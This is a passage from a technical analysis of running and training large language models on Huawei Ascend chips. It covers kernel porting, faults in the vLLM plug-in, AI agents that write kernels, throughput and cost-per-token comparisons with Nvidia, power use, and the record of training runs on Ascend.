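| DeepEP | Moves data between chips, mainly to and from experts | Both labs, because GLM-5 and Kimi K3 are mixture-of-experts models |
| TileKernels | Handles routine vector arithmetic and memory operations | Both labs, where their models use the same operations |
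| FlashMLA | Calculates attention over a selection of earlier tokens | Z.ai for GLM-5, which works this way; not Moonshot for K3's 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers |
| DeepSelect | Picks selected items out of large sets of data | Probably Z.ai, to choose the tokens for GLM-5's attention |

DeepSeek says that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This matters because training needs kernels that inference does not. But on the day of the release, 雷峰网 reported that DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia for training.

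Even DeepSeek, which was working closely with Huawei, was still tuning its kernels two months after the release. In November it added a kernel to FlashMLA that combines attention with the small operations before and after it. It also improved the existing kernels, which reached 98.5 per cent of the hardware's limit in prefill and 86.1 per cent in decode, according to 东方财富网's *DeepSeek×昇腾950适配再提升* (2026).

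On 1 December DeepSeek also published DeepInfer, the framework it uses to serve DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to customers. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the framework includes kernels and code for communication, memory management and scheduling, and that it runs on both Ascend and Nvidia Blackwell chips. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets other companies change the code and use it commercially.

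Z.ai and Moonshot could not run their own models on DeepSeek's open-source inference code without changing it. The public version supports only DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and offline inference, which means processing a prepared batch of prompts instead of live requests, according to Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. On Huawei hardware, it requires the Ascend 950. Either lab would have to add its model's layers and connect the code to a system that handles customers' requests. Z.ai already has such a system for Chinese chips, so it may prefer to borrow individual parts of DeepSeek's code.

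### What the vLLM plug-in leaves to do

A lab that only wants to run a model can start more easily with Huawei's plug-in for vLLM. At an event in December, Huawei's Hu Ting compared the plug-in mechanism to a universal socket that lets different chips connect to vLLM. Both labs can use the plug-in, and public instructions already exist for running their models with it.

Yu's experience suggests that the plug-in, vLLM-Ascend, can fit much less exactly than the comparison implies. It is a separate body of code that replaces large parts of vLLM and supports only some of its features. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, used it on a server with 16 Ascend 910s to grade other models' answers with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and to run a version of that model that could interpret medical images.

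The two jobs required twelve changes to the plug-in's source code. In one case, the plug-in allocated memory for the attention layers only if it recognised the model as text-only. The server therefore started normally with the image model but crashed on the first real request.

Another fault was harder to notice because the model kept producing text, although the text was wrong. DeepSeek's model passes several parallel versions of its intermediate results from layer to layer. When Yu split the model into two stages on different chips, the plug-in merged these versions at the end of the first stage and gave the second stage identical copies of the result. Nobody had tested this path because DeepSeek's text-only model normally runs in a single stage.

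Yu also had to turn off two features meant to increase speed, because they did not work with images. The image model then did at least as well on standard tests as it had in its original software, so the port was correct. A newer version of the plug-in may have fixed some of these faults, but they arose where Yu combined features in a way that others had not tried, and the two labs are likely to do the same. Both use unusual attention designs and spread their models over many chips, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.4 also accept images.

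New models can cause trouble on Nvidia chips too. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's own TensorRT-LLM did not work well with DeepSeek V4, and had to repair part of its kernel code. But a lab using Nvidia chips has far more tested code and experienced engineers to turn to than one using Ascend.

### Getting AI to write the kernels

If AI models could write good Ascend kernels, the shortage of specialists would matter less, but at first they did badly. Pan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models produced working CUDA kernels on the first try 44 to 53 per cent of the time, but working Ascend C kernels at most 2.1 per cent of the time. The researchers suspect that much of the gap is due to a lack of public Ascend C code for models to learn from.

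One solution, used in *AscendCraft* (2026), is to have the model first describe a kernel in a small, simpler language designed for the purpose, and then translate it into Ascend C in several restricted steps. Of 52 kernels, 98.1 per cent compiled and 90.4 per cent gave correct results. Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from 2025, scored 13.0 per cent on the same benchmark without this help. Newer general models would probably do better.

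Another system, AgenticCANN, gives the model written guidance about the hardware, such as formulas for choosing tile sizes and examples of working kernels. According to Pan and colleagues, this raised the success rate on the 910B from 57 to 86 per cent for elementwise operations, which treat each number separately. The rate was 56 per cent for fused kernels, which combine several operations. The matrix multiplication with a softmax is a fused kernel, as are many of the kernels that matter most to the labs.

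Pan and colleagues at Huawei report the best results so far with their own system, CAKE. In CAKE, an AI agent turns a request into an exact specification and a slow but correct PyTorch version. It then writes the tiling program and the kernel, builds an installable package and tests it on a real chip. If something fails, the agent returns to the stage that probably caused the problem. It can also produce several variants of a working kernel, measure their speed and develop the fastest further.

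In tests of CAKE on 53 operations on the 950PR, the kernels passed all 1,060 standard test cases and 4,167 of 4,240 hidden ones, and were on average a third faster than the benchmark's baseline. In one case, 20 rounds of further development cut a kernel's running time by 46.6 per cent. These are combined results from the system's evaluations, so they do not show how often a single attempt succeeds.

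The benchmark, *CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan, Su and colleagues, 2026), comes largely from the same team as CAKE, with two lead authors in common. Its hidden cases make it harder to tune the system to known tests, but an independent benchmark would be more convincing.

Kernels that pass such tests may still perform poorly in a real training run. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), which describes training DeepSeek models on Ascend, explains that production kernels have to be fast under the data sizes, memory pressure and storage layouts of the full training job. Its agent, AuraKernel, therefore uses measurements from the whole training process instead of testing each kernel on its own.

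CAKE is open source and works with existing language models, so Z.ai and Moonshot could try it with their own. Z.ai has not published a success rate for the agent that helped write its serving kernels, so it cannot be compared with Huawei's.

### How much engineering time it takes

**Neither Z.ai nor Moonshot has disclosed how many engineers worked on Ascend or how long the work took.** DeepSeek's announcement of its Ascend tools gives neither figure. Yu counts the changes to the plug-in but not the hours spent on them.

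雷峰网 reports that senior engineers often spend several weeks optimising a single kernel with more than a thousand lines of code. At three weeks each, the 53 operations in Huawei's benchmark would take one engineer 159 weeks, or about three years, and ten engineers about 16 weeks. This is only an illustration, since many operations are simpler and Huawei already supplies kernels for common ones, while a difficult attention kernel could take much longer.

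Chi and Xu report a much shorter time for FlagOS, an open-source software stack from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which can reportedly adapt a new model to 12 kinds of chip within a day. That probably covers getting the model to run with kernels that mostly exist already, but not making it fast enough to serve customers cheaply.

Engineers also have to repeat this work for each new model design. Gao and colleagues point out that every new model family brings new kinds of attention and new ways of choosing experts, which engineers have to divide and schedule again for Ascend. A lab can reuse its kernels if it keeps its architecture, but it has to redo the work if it changes the architecture as much as Moonshot did with K3.

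How much of this work the labs must do themselves depends partly on Huawei. DeepSeek said Huawei's engineers gave it their full support and worked with it on the kernels and a 128-chip system. Huawei also did the published work on adapting K3 to Ascend. If it gives Z.ai and Moonshot as much help as it gave DeepSeek, they will need fewer specialists of their own, but no source describes such an agreement with either lab.

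## How well do Ascend chips run finished models?

Ascend chips can serve very large models to paying customers at good speeds. DeepSeek reports doing so, and MiniMax, an AI company in Shanghai, claims that its newest model on Huawei's chips matches rival models on Nvidia's. The chips themselves are much harder to compare, because each company chose its own model, prompts and way of counting tokens.

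### What the figures measure

Throughput is the number of tokens a system handles per second, usually divided by the number of chips. It determines how much an operator can sell. Users care more about how long they wait for the first token and how many tokens per second they get after that. Decoding for more users at once raises a chip's throughput but gives each user fewer tokens per second.

Cost per token is a chip's hourly cost, including its share of the building and electricity, divided by the tokens it handles in that hour. Energy per token is power divided by throughput. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and produces 500 tokens a second uses 2 joules per token.

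A chip's reported throughput depends on whether cached tokens are counted. On 1 December 2026 DeepSeek published figures from its live service on the Ascend 950DT. According to ifeng Tech, each fully loaded chip handled 26,030 prompt tokens a second in prefill, or 929,600 including tokens whose results were already in the cache. The cache covered 97.2 per cent of the input, so the lower figure counts only the remaining 2.8 per cent (26,030 ÷ 0.028 ≈ 929,600).

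Costs vary just as much. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* gives a cost of $0.009 per million tokens when each user gets 50 tokens a second. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) gives $0.156 on the GB300 for the same model and speed per user, 17 times as much. The higher figure counts only output tokens and assumes prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. The lower figure is for programming agents, which repeatedly resend long conversations, and it almost certainly counts the tokens in those prompts too.

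Speeds per user are also hard to compare without knowing how many users shared the hardware. One agent with a GB300 rack to itself got 848 tokens a second from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026). DeepSeek's customers, who shared machines, got 138 tokens a second from the same model on the 950DT.

Speculative decoding also complicates measurements of speed. A small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them together and keeps the correct ones. If a step takes 20 milliseconds and yields 2.5 tokens on average, the user gets 125 tokens a second. If the text is harder to guess, the same step might yield only 1.5 tokens, or 75 a second. Huawei avoids this problem by publishing the time per step and letting customers calculate the speed from their own average number of tokens per step,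 which Shan and colleagues consider an elegant solution.

### A limit worked by hand

The limits below are only an illustration, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash on 950DTs with the announced specifications.

At 8 bits per parameter, the weights take up 320 GB, so the model needs at least three chips with 144 GB each. That leaves 112 GB for users' caches. For each new token, the chips must read 18 GB of active weights, which takes 4.5 milliseconds at 4 TB/s. A single user could therefore get at most 222 tokens a second. At 8 TB/s, the bandwidth of Nvidia's B300, reading takes 2.25 milliseconds and the limit is 444 tokens a second.

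This assumes that the chips take turns, each handling a third of the layers. If they split every layer and read their shares at the same time, the three 950DTs need only 1.5 milliseconds, plus the time to exchange results. The table assumes this second arrangement. It also assumes that the cache takes 10 kilobytes per token, an invented figure, and that the chips read the whole cache for each new token.

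Batching helps a mixture-of-experts model less than it helps a dense one. With a hundred users, their tokens need different experts, so the chips read nearly all 320 GB of weights at each step instead of 18 GB.

| Chips | Users | Tokens in each conversation | Time per step | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three with 144 GB | 1 | 100,000 | 1.6 ms | 632 | 211 |
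| Three with 144 GB | 112 | 100,000 | 36 ms | 28 | 1,037 |
| Three with 144 GB | 1,120 | 10,000 | 36 ms | 28 | 10,370 |
| Four with 96 GB | 64 | 100,000 | 24 ms | 42 | 667 |

Serving 112 users instead of one raises throughput fivefold but cuts each user's speed by more than 95 per cent. Shortening the conversations to 10,000 tokens then makes room for ten times as many users and raises throughput tenfold. Each user's speed stays the same because a full chip reads its entire memory once per step, and reading 144 GB at 4 TB/s takes 36 milliseconds. A company could therefore truthfully advertise either 1,037 or 10,370 tokens a second for the same chip, model and speed per user, depending on conversation length.

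The last row uses the 96 GB per chip that Huawei lists on its product pages. The weights then need four chips and leave less room for caches. Throughput per chip therefore falls by more than a third, although each user gets answers faster.

Real systems fall short of these limits because the chips also spend time on arithmetic and communication. However, GLM-5.3-Flash reads only part of its cache for each token, which helps with long conversations.

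### Results on the 910C

Huawei published its best-known inference results in 2025. It ran DeepSeek-R1, then a leading open model, on the CloudMatrix384, a system of 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip handled 6,688 tokens a second in prefill and 1,943 in decode, according to Forrester.

In the decode test, users waited less than 50 milliseconds for each token, so they got at least 20 a second. At that speed, each chip's 1,943 tokens a second is enough for about 97 users. When Huawei tightened the limit to 15 milliseconds, making answers a little over three times as fast, throughput fell by nearly three quarters to 538 tokens a second, enough for about eight users per chip.

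Forrester describes these results as better than the H100's on similar loads. Huawei made a narrower claim, comparing tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed. It reported 1.29 tokens a second in decode for each trillion operations a second the chip can theoretically perform. That implies a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second for the 910C, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100. An H100 could therefore score up to 24 per cent lower on Huawei's measure and still produce more tokens.

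These results are now old, and neither Z.ai nor Moonshot made the model tested. SGLang publishes guides with recommended settings for running Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on Ascend servers of the same generation. The speeds per user below are calculated from the time per token in each guide.

| Model | Cards | Prompt and answer, tokens | Time per token | Tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
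| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 3,500 and 1,500 | 20 ms | 50 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 128,000 and 1,000 | 100 ms | 10 |
| GLM-5.1 | 16 | 3,500 and 1,500 | 41 ms | 24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 48 | 128,000 and 1,000, with 90 per cent of the prompt cached | 32 ms | 31 |

Ten tokens a second is fast enough for someone reading a chatbot's answer, but a coding agent that writes 10,000 tokens to finish a task would take nearly 17 minutes. The guide lists that speed under settings for high throughput, so an operator could probably offer faster answers by serving fewer people at once, but the tables do not give the total throughput at either speed.

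### DeepSeek's live service on the 950DT

DeepSeek's December figures are the best evidence so far of how the newer chips perform, because they come from serving real customers. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950*, reports that they cover two hours on 1 December, when prompts averaged 98,440 tokens. DeepSeek reported a median wait of 277 milliseconds for the first token and called the speed and economy of the service among the best in the world.

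The short wait depends heavily on the cache. Because 97.2 per cent of the input is already cached, an average request contains only about 2,800 new tokens, which one chip can process in about 0.11 seconds at the reported rate. Without the cache, processing the whole prompt would take 3.8 seconds. A service whose customers mostly send new documents would be much slower on the same hardware.

The model also suits the chip because it needs relatively little computation and memory per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but activates only about 8 billion for each input token and 16 billion for each output token, according to 腾讯科技's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账*. Its main cache takes up about 890 bytes per token, so a conversation of 98,440 tokens needs only 88 megabytes. At the 10 kilobytes per token assumed in the worked example, the same conversation would need nearly a gigabyte.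 Moonshot could not expect the same speeds from Kimi K3, which has five times as many parameters.

The closest thing to a comparison with Nvidia is DeepSeek's revenue per chip. The company calculated that a 950DT earned 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices, which Chi and Xu convert to $17.60. *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) reports that DeepSeek gave a figure of $38 per GPU-hour in October, also at off-peak prices. If the October figure came from Nvidia Blackwell chips, each of them did about 2.2 times as much work as a 950DT.

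That ratio is plausible, since the B300 has twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. But as 腾讯科技 points out, DeepSeek did not disclose which chips were in the October cluster. They could have included Ascends. Both figures are also theoretical revenue, calculated from token counts and list prices, so they would change with the share of cached prompts even if the chips ran at the same speed.

### MiniMax's comparison with the GB300

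MiniMax released its M4 model on 4 December. According to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026), it has 2.74 trillion parameters, 66 billion of them active. That makes it almost as large as Kimi K3. Downing (2026) reports in *Huawei’s Ascend 950DT reportedly matches Nvidia GB300 decode speeds on MiniMax M4* that MiniMax claims M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second per chip in decode on the 950DT, matching rival models on the GB300.

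A rate of 1,589 tokens a second is physically possible, since at two operations per active parameter it requires about 0.21 PFLOPS, roughly a fifth of the 950DT's peak 8-bit speed. But a GB300 chip running a model with as many active parameters at that rate would use less than 2 per cent of its peak 4-bit speed. Either memory or communication limited the Nvidia chips, or their software was poorly tuned.

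**MiniMax compared different models on different chips**, so its result reflects differences in both. M4's design alone has a large effect. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said that attention in M4 uses only about 0.2 per cent of the data, or 200 tokens of a 100,000-token conversation. This makes it practical to keep much of the cache on solid-state drives, which are far slower than HBM but hold far more, leaving room in the chips' own memory for more users.

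Yan said M4's overall efficiency had improved 55-fold in two months. He did not break this down, but if redesigning the model and its software can produce anything like that gain, it could easily hide a twofold or fivefold difference between chips. Nvidia's chips can also use sparse attention and solid-state drives.

A fair test would run M4 on both chips with the same prompts, precision and speed for each user, after engineers had tuned the software for each chip. M4 is open source, so someone else could run this test. They could also compare two Chinese chips, because MiniMax has deployed M4 on both Alibaba's Zhenwu M890 and the 950DT, according to 科创板日报's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026).

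### Independent tests and paper estimates

SemiAnalysis, which runs a large public benchmark called InferenceX, is the likeliest source of such a test. Its pages, such as SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3.1 Flash Inference Benchmarks*, report speed and cost from runs that outsiders can reproduce, but the chips they name are Nvidia's and AMD's. In June, Shan and colleagues wrote that they had Huawei results for DeepSeek V4 and planned to compare them with the H200 and B200 in the same test. **No source reports an independent, like-for-like comparison of a full model on Ascend and Nvidia chips.**

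Shan and colleagues examined a step-by-step recording of DeepSeek V4 running on 16 Ascend 950DT chips. The chips calculated and exchanged data at the same time, and some of the smaller jobs ran entirely during larger ones, so they added no time. This is good evidence that Huawei's software uses the chips sensibly, but it doesn't show how many tokens an Nvidia chip would produce in the same time.

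Shan and Patel tested the 950PR one component at a time. Memory reads, for example, slowed by about a third as the chip filled up. Their results can't be converted into tokens per second, because that speed also depends on the model, the software and the links between chips.

Other comparisons are based on specifications. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* calculates that 4.5 to 5.1 of the 950-series chips match one Nvidia Blackwell, and reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, estimated the ratio at four to one. DeepSeek's revenue figures suggest a ratio closer to two. The higher and lower ratios could both be right, because Huawei is further behind Nvidia in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth.

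Huawei advertises the 950PR as having 2.8 times the performance of Nvidia's H20, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* (2026). Nvidia deliberately slowed the H20's arithmetic to comply with export rules, so the chip is easy to beat on that measure. The H20 has more than twice the 950PR's memory bandwidth, so it could still be the better chip for decode.

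| Result | Conditions | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,943 tokens a second per 910C | DeepSeek-R1, decode, under 50 ms per token | Measured by Huawei |
| 138 tokens a second per user on the 950DT | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, average prompt of 98,440 tokens, 97.2 per cent cached | Measured by DeepSeek over two hours |
| 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT | MiniMax M4, decode | Claimed by MiniMax |
| 134 to 182 nanoseconds per memory read on the 950PR | No model | Measured independently by Shan and Patel |
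| 2.8 times the performance of an H20 | 950PR card | Claimed by Huawei |
| 4.5 to 5.1 chips of the 950 series per Blackwell | No model | Calculated from specifications |
| More tokens per watt than the B300 | Kimi K3 on the 950DT | Calculated from specifications by an internet user |

### Power

Huawei's older systems need a lot of electricity. Forrester reports that the CloudMatrix384 draws 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system. It has 5.3 times as many chips, so it draws about a quarter less power per chip, including the rest of the equipment. But each chip does much less work, and Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) found in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia's system delivers 2.6 times as much arithmetic per watt.

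The best measurements of energy per token are for Nvidia chips. Shan and colleagues put the B200's power use at 2.17 kilowatts per chip, including its share of cooling and other overheads. When DeepSeek V4 came out, a megawatt of B200s produced about 300,000 tokens a second while giving each user 50 tokens a second. By 5 June, better software had raised the total to almost 500,000, which cut the energy per token from 3.3 joules to about 2.

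The 910C's energy use per token isn't directly comparable with the B200's, because Huawei's test used a much smaller model and gave each user as few as 20 tokens a second instead of 50. At about 600 watts and 1,943 tokens a second, the 910C uses 0.31 joules per token, less than a sixth of the B200's figure, but the 600 watts covers only the chip.

No one has published a measurement of energy per token for the 950 series, only the calculation for Kimi K3 that ifeng reported in July. The 950DT has half the memory bandwidth of the B300, so if bandwidth alone set decode speed, it would have to draw less than half as much power to use less energy per token.

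The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested drew 203 watts even with no program running. An operator that keeps thousands of chips ready for busy periods pays for this idle power.

### Can Ascend match Nvidia's cost per token?

Z.ai claims that Chinese chips match Nvidia's cost per token for GLM-5.3-Flash. For this to be true, a chip that produces a third as many tokens as an Nvidia chip must cost a third as much per hour to own and run.

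For the B300 side of the comparison, SemiAnalysis puts throughput at 71,955 tokens a second per chip, or 259 million an hour. At $0.009 per million tokens, that comes to about $2.33 an hour per chip.

Prices for Ascend chips are hard to find. *Huawei's Ascend 950PR Wins ByteDance and Alibaba Orders* (dearhueman, 2026), a post on a small news site that cites Reuters, gives $6,900 to $9,700 per 950PR card. If a chip costs $9,700, its share of the server, network and building costs another $9,700, and everything lasts four years, the total is $0.55 an hour before electricity. Electricity for 1.5 kilowatts at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $0.15, bringing the total to $0.70 an hour.

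On these assumptions, **the Ascend chip costs no more per token than a B300 if it processes at least 30 per cent as many tokens**. If it processes half as many, as the memory bandwidth of the 950DT suggests, each token costs 40 per cent less than on the B300. If it processes a fifth as many, in line with Tech Buzz China's calculation, each token costs 50 per cent more. Z.ai's claim is therefore believable for work that is mostly decode but doubtful for work that is mostly prefill.

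The calculation favours Huawei in one respect, because it combines the price of the 950PR with the speed of the 950DT, whose faster memory probably makes it more expensive. Before the 950PR went into mass production, The Information reported that bulk orders from Chinese technology companies had raised its price by 20 per cent within weeks. If that increase comes on top of the $9,700, the break-even point rises to 35 per cent.

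The price of the Nvidia chip matters even more. The price in the Qingyang documents is about 4.5 times the American rate. At that price, a B300 would cost about $10.50 an hour, and an Ascend chip would break even with 7 per cent of the B300's throughput. A Chinese lab could therefore save money by choosing Ascend over smuggled or scarce Nvidia chips, even if an American company would lose money on the same choice.

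Electricity has less influence. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the B200's 2.17 kilowatts cost 22 cents an hour, less than a tenth of the $2.33. If an Ascend system used 2.6 times as much energy per token, its other costs per token would have to be about 16 per cent lower than Nvidia's to make up for it. Power matters more when a site cannot get more of it, because energy per token then limits how many customers the site can serve.

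All of this assumes the chips are busy. If the Ascend chips work only half the time while the Nvidia chips stay fully loaded, the break-even point rises from 30 to about 55 per cent. The Ascend chips may have been used much less than that in Z.ai's week-long test, which processed about 1,000 tokens a second for each of the reported 100,000 chips. At $0.70 an hour, each chip would cost about $0.19 per million tokens, about twenty times SemiAnalysis's figure for the B300, if both count prompts in the same way. Z.ai's claim probably refers to the cost of chips running at full load, since it can hardly refer to the cost of keeping all those chips available for the week.

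Finally, the cost of running models on Nvidia chips keeps falling as the software improves. *Nvidia says software cuts DeepSeek V4 token costs fivefold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Nvidia achieved reductions of up to fivefold on Blackwell in about a month. In November, doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) claimed three times the peak throughput of vLLM for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the B200. If Z.ai compared its carefully tuned system with Nvidia chips running standard software, the costs could have looked equal in August even though a well-tuned Nvidia system would have been much cheaper.

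## Can a frontier model be trained on Ascend?

Huawei and China Telecom have pre-trained large language models on Ascend chips, including one with more than a trillion parameters. The delivery company Meituan has trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Chinese chips, but has not said who made them. No leading lab has published a detailed account of pre-training its best model on Ascend, and DeepSeek reportedly tried and failed to train a model on the chips in 2025.

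### Why training is harder to move than inference

Inference is easy to divide among small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep running. Pre-training is a single calculation that the whole cluster performs in steps. In each step, groups of chips process different pieces of text and calculate gradients, which show how each parameter should change to reduce the model's errors. The groups then average their gradients and update their parameters, so they all start the next step with the same model.

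*Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes how China Telecom and Huawei trained a family of models on Ascend chips. When they trained a 438-billion-parameter model on 4,096 devices, each step took about 40 seconds. A step can't begin until the slowest chips have finished the previous one, so the devices had to synchronise more than 2,000 times a day.

At this scale, small faults in the setup become expensive. Ascend chips have a power-saving mode that lowers their clock speed when operations are very short. A mixture-of-experts model has many short operations, so the chips kept slowing down during training. Throughput rose by 25 to 30 per cent after the team changed the chips' built-in software (firmware), which few customers could do without Huawei's help.

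Training also needs more precise numbers than inference. BF16, a common 16-bit format, has no value between 1 and about 1.008. If a training step adds 0.001 to a parameter that equals 1, the result rounds back to 1. Training software therefore usually keeps a 32-bit copy of every parameter, plus two 32-bit running averages that help it choose the size of each change. With the 16-bit parameter and its gradient, this comes to 16 bytes per parameter. A model with 1.6 trillion parameters then needs 25,600 GB, the combined memory of 200 Ascend 910Cs, before the chips store any intermediate results. Serving the same model at one byte per parameter takes 1,600 GB.

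Small numerical differences between platforms also matter more in training, because each step builds on the last. Before one run on thousands of devices, Liu and colleagues compared training on two kinds of hardware and found that the model's errors matched at first but differed after the first parameter update. The cause was a difference in how the two software frameworks applied weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly at each step, and not a fault in the chips' arithmetic. A lab that moves from Nvidia to Ascend has to find such discrepancies before it commits a large cluster for months.

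### How much of the chips' speed training uses

Engineers measure the efficiency of a training run by the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model, known as model FLOPs utilization (MFU). Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so the share is

6 × active parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip).

The invented model from the first section, with 32 billion active parameters, needs 192 billion operations per token. If 10,000 chips with a peak of 1 PFLOPS each process 15.6 million tokens a second, they perform 3 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second out of a possible 10¹⁹, or 30 per cent.

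Nvidia users also fall far short of their chips' peak. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21 per cent of peak for steady pre-training on Nvidia B300s, or 18 per cent including the slow periods after restarts. Each share is relative to the chip's own peak, so a chip with a higher share can still be slower.

### How failures turn into lost time

The earlier assumption of one failure per chip every five years is close to Meta's experience training Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one per chip every 5.8 years. At the assumed rate, a cluster of 10,000 chips has a failure every 263 minutes.

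If the lab saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work on average. Restarting the cluster takes, say, another 20 minutes. Each cycle then lasts 283 minutes and produces 248 minutes of useful work, or 88 per cent. Two weeks of work takes 16 days. The table repeats this calculation for other cases.

| Chips | One failure per chip every | Time between failures | Useful time | Two weeks of work takes |
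|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 years | 4.4 hours | 88% | 16 days |
| 10,000 | 20 months | 1.5 hours | 67% | 21 days |
| 50,000 | 5 years | 53 minutes | 52% | 27 days |
| 50,000 | 17 years | 2.9 hours | 82% | 17 days |

A lab that makes up for slow chips by using more of them therefore has more failures. It can lose less training time to them by saving checkpoints more often, restarting faster or keeping spare servers ready. **No source gives a failure rate per Ascend chip**, so nobody outside Huawei and its customers can tell which row is closest to a real Ascend cluster.

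Some faults do not stop the run. A chip may flip a single bit and pass on a wrong number, which spreads through the averaged gradients to every copy of the model. If the lab notices only days later, it has to roll back to a checkpoint from before the fault.

### Huawei's successes and DeepSeek's failure in 2025

Huawei published the earliest detailed evidence, using its own Pangu models. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a dense model with 135 billion parameters, pre-trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, over 50% more than Z.ai needed for GLM-5. Huawei changed how the model rescales numbers between layers and says this eliminated loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's errors that can ruin a training run.

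So by April 2025, Ascend clusters could do enough arithmetic to train a very large model. But dense models are easier to train in one respect, because the chips don't have to send tokens back and forth between experts.

The next month, Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reported on training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. It describes how engineers raised the share of the chips' peak speed used in training from 18.9 per cent on about 4,000 chips to 30.0 per cent on about 6,000. They reorganised the traffic between experts so that less of it crossed the slower links between servers, and moved experts between chips to even out the work. The final system processed 1.46 million tokens a second. At that rate, training on 20 trillion tokens would take more than five months.

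The engineers had also designed the model to suit the chip. They simulated about 10,000 possible designs on the Ascend 910B and chose one with relatively few, wide layers. With this shape, the chips do more arithmetic for each number they fetch or send, which helps because the 910B is stronger in arithmetic than in memory bandwidth or communication. In the simulation, a version with 61 layers trained nearly 15 per cent faster than an otherwise identical version with 66.

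DeepSeek had much less success that year. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the lab had tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips after officials encouraged it to use them. Huawei sent a team of engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia for training and kept working with Ascend for inference. According to the report, the problems delayed R2, which DeepSeek had planned to release in May.

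The Pangu results and the R2 failure are compatible. Huawei could choose a model that suited its chips and change any layer of the software, including the firmware, whereas DeepSeek had built its methods around Nvidia chips. Having Huawei's engineers on site was not enough for DeepSeek in 2025, and Z.ai and Moonshot would start from a similar position.

By December 2025 China Telecom had trained its largest TeleChat3 model, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend devices. Liu and colleagues write that the whole family was trained "end-to-end" on Ascend. They say training reached a high share of the hardware's peak speed but give no number. Most of the work they describe is routine engineering. For example, they reserved some processor cores in each server for training so that monitoring programs could not interrupt it, and this improved throughput by 10 to 15 per cent on large clusters.

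### Refining DeepSeek V4

In June 2026, Huawei and three research institutions in Shenzhen completed post-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. The chip count comes from a social media post by the Shenzhen government, reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). Feng does not list DeepSeek among the participants, so outsiders apparently did this work on a model that DeepSeek had already trained and published.

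*SLAI T-Rex*, the technical report from one of those institutions, describes how researchers specialised the model in operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes. They continued its pre-training on documents about the subject, then fine-tuned it on worked examples. Its average score on four tests rose from 70 to 77 per cent. The researchers updated all the model's parameters, which requires nearly the same machinery as pre-training from scratch, but for a much shorter time.

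With the published software used as a starting point, the chips reached only 11.67 per cent of their peak speed. Communication took up 52 per cent of the time the chips spent running kernels. Little of that was traffic between experts, which the SuperPoD's fast links handled well. The chips spent far more time combining partial results and passing work from one group of layers to the next.

Much of this came from a shortage of memory. The researchers had to split each layer among four processors to make the model fit, and every split adds communication. They reduced this to two for the attention layers, moved some of the training data they needed to keep into the servers' ordinary memory, and rewrote slow kernels. **The share of peak speed rose to 34.22 per cent, almost three times the starting figure.**

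Comparing this 34 per cent with the 21 per cent in the *Beam Model Technical Report* makes Ascend look better than it is, because the 910C has a lower peak speed. Its 16-bit peak is about 750 trillion operations a second, half the 8-bit peak implied by Huawei's inference tests, so at 34 per cent it performs about 257 trillion useful operations a second. The B300s have a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion, so at 21 per cent each performs about 470 trillion, 1.8 times as many. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained different models.

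There is less evidence of stability. The longest run with reported results used a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on eight servers with 128 processors. It completed all 800 steps without skipping any. With 128 examples per step and up to 8,192 tokens per example, the run processed at most 840 million tokens, about one forty-thousandth of what a lab now uses to pre-train a large model.

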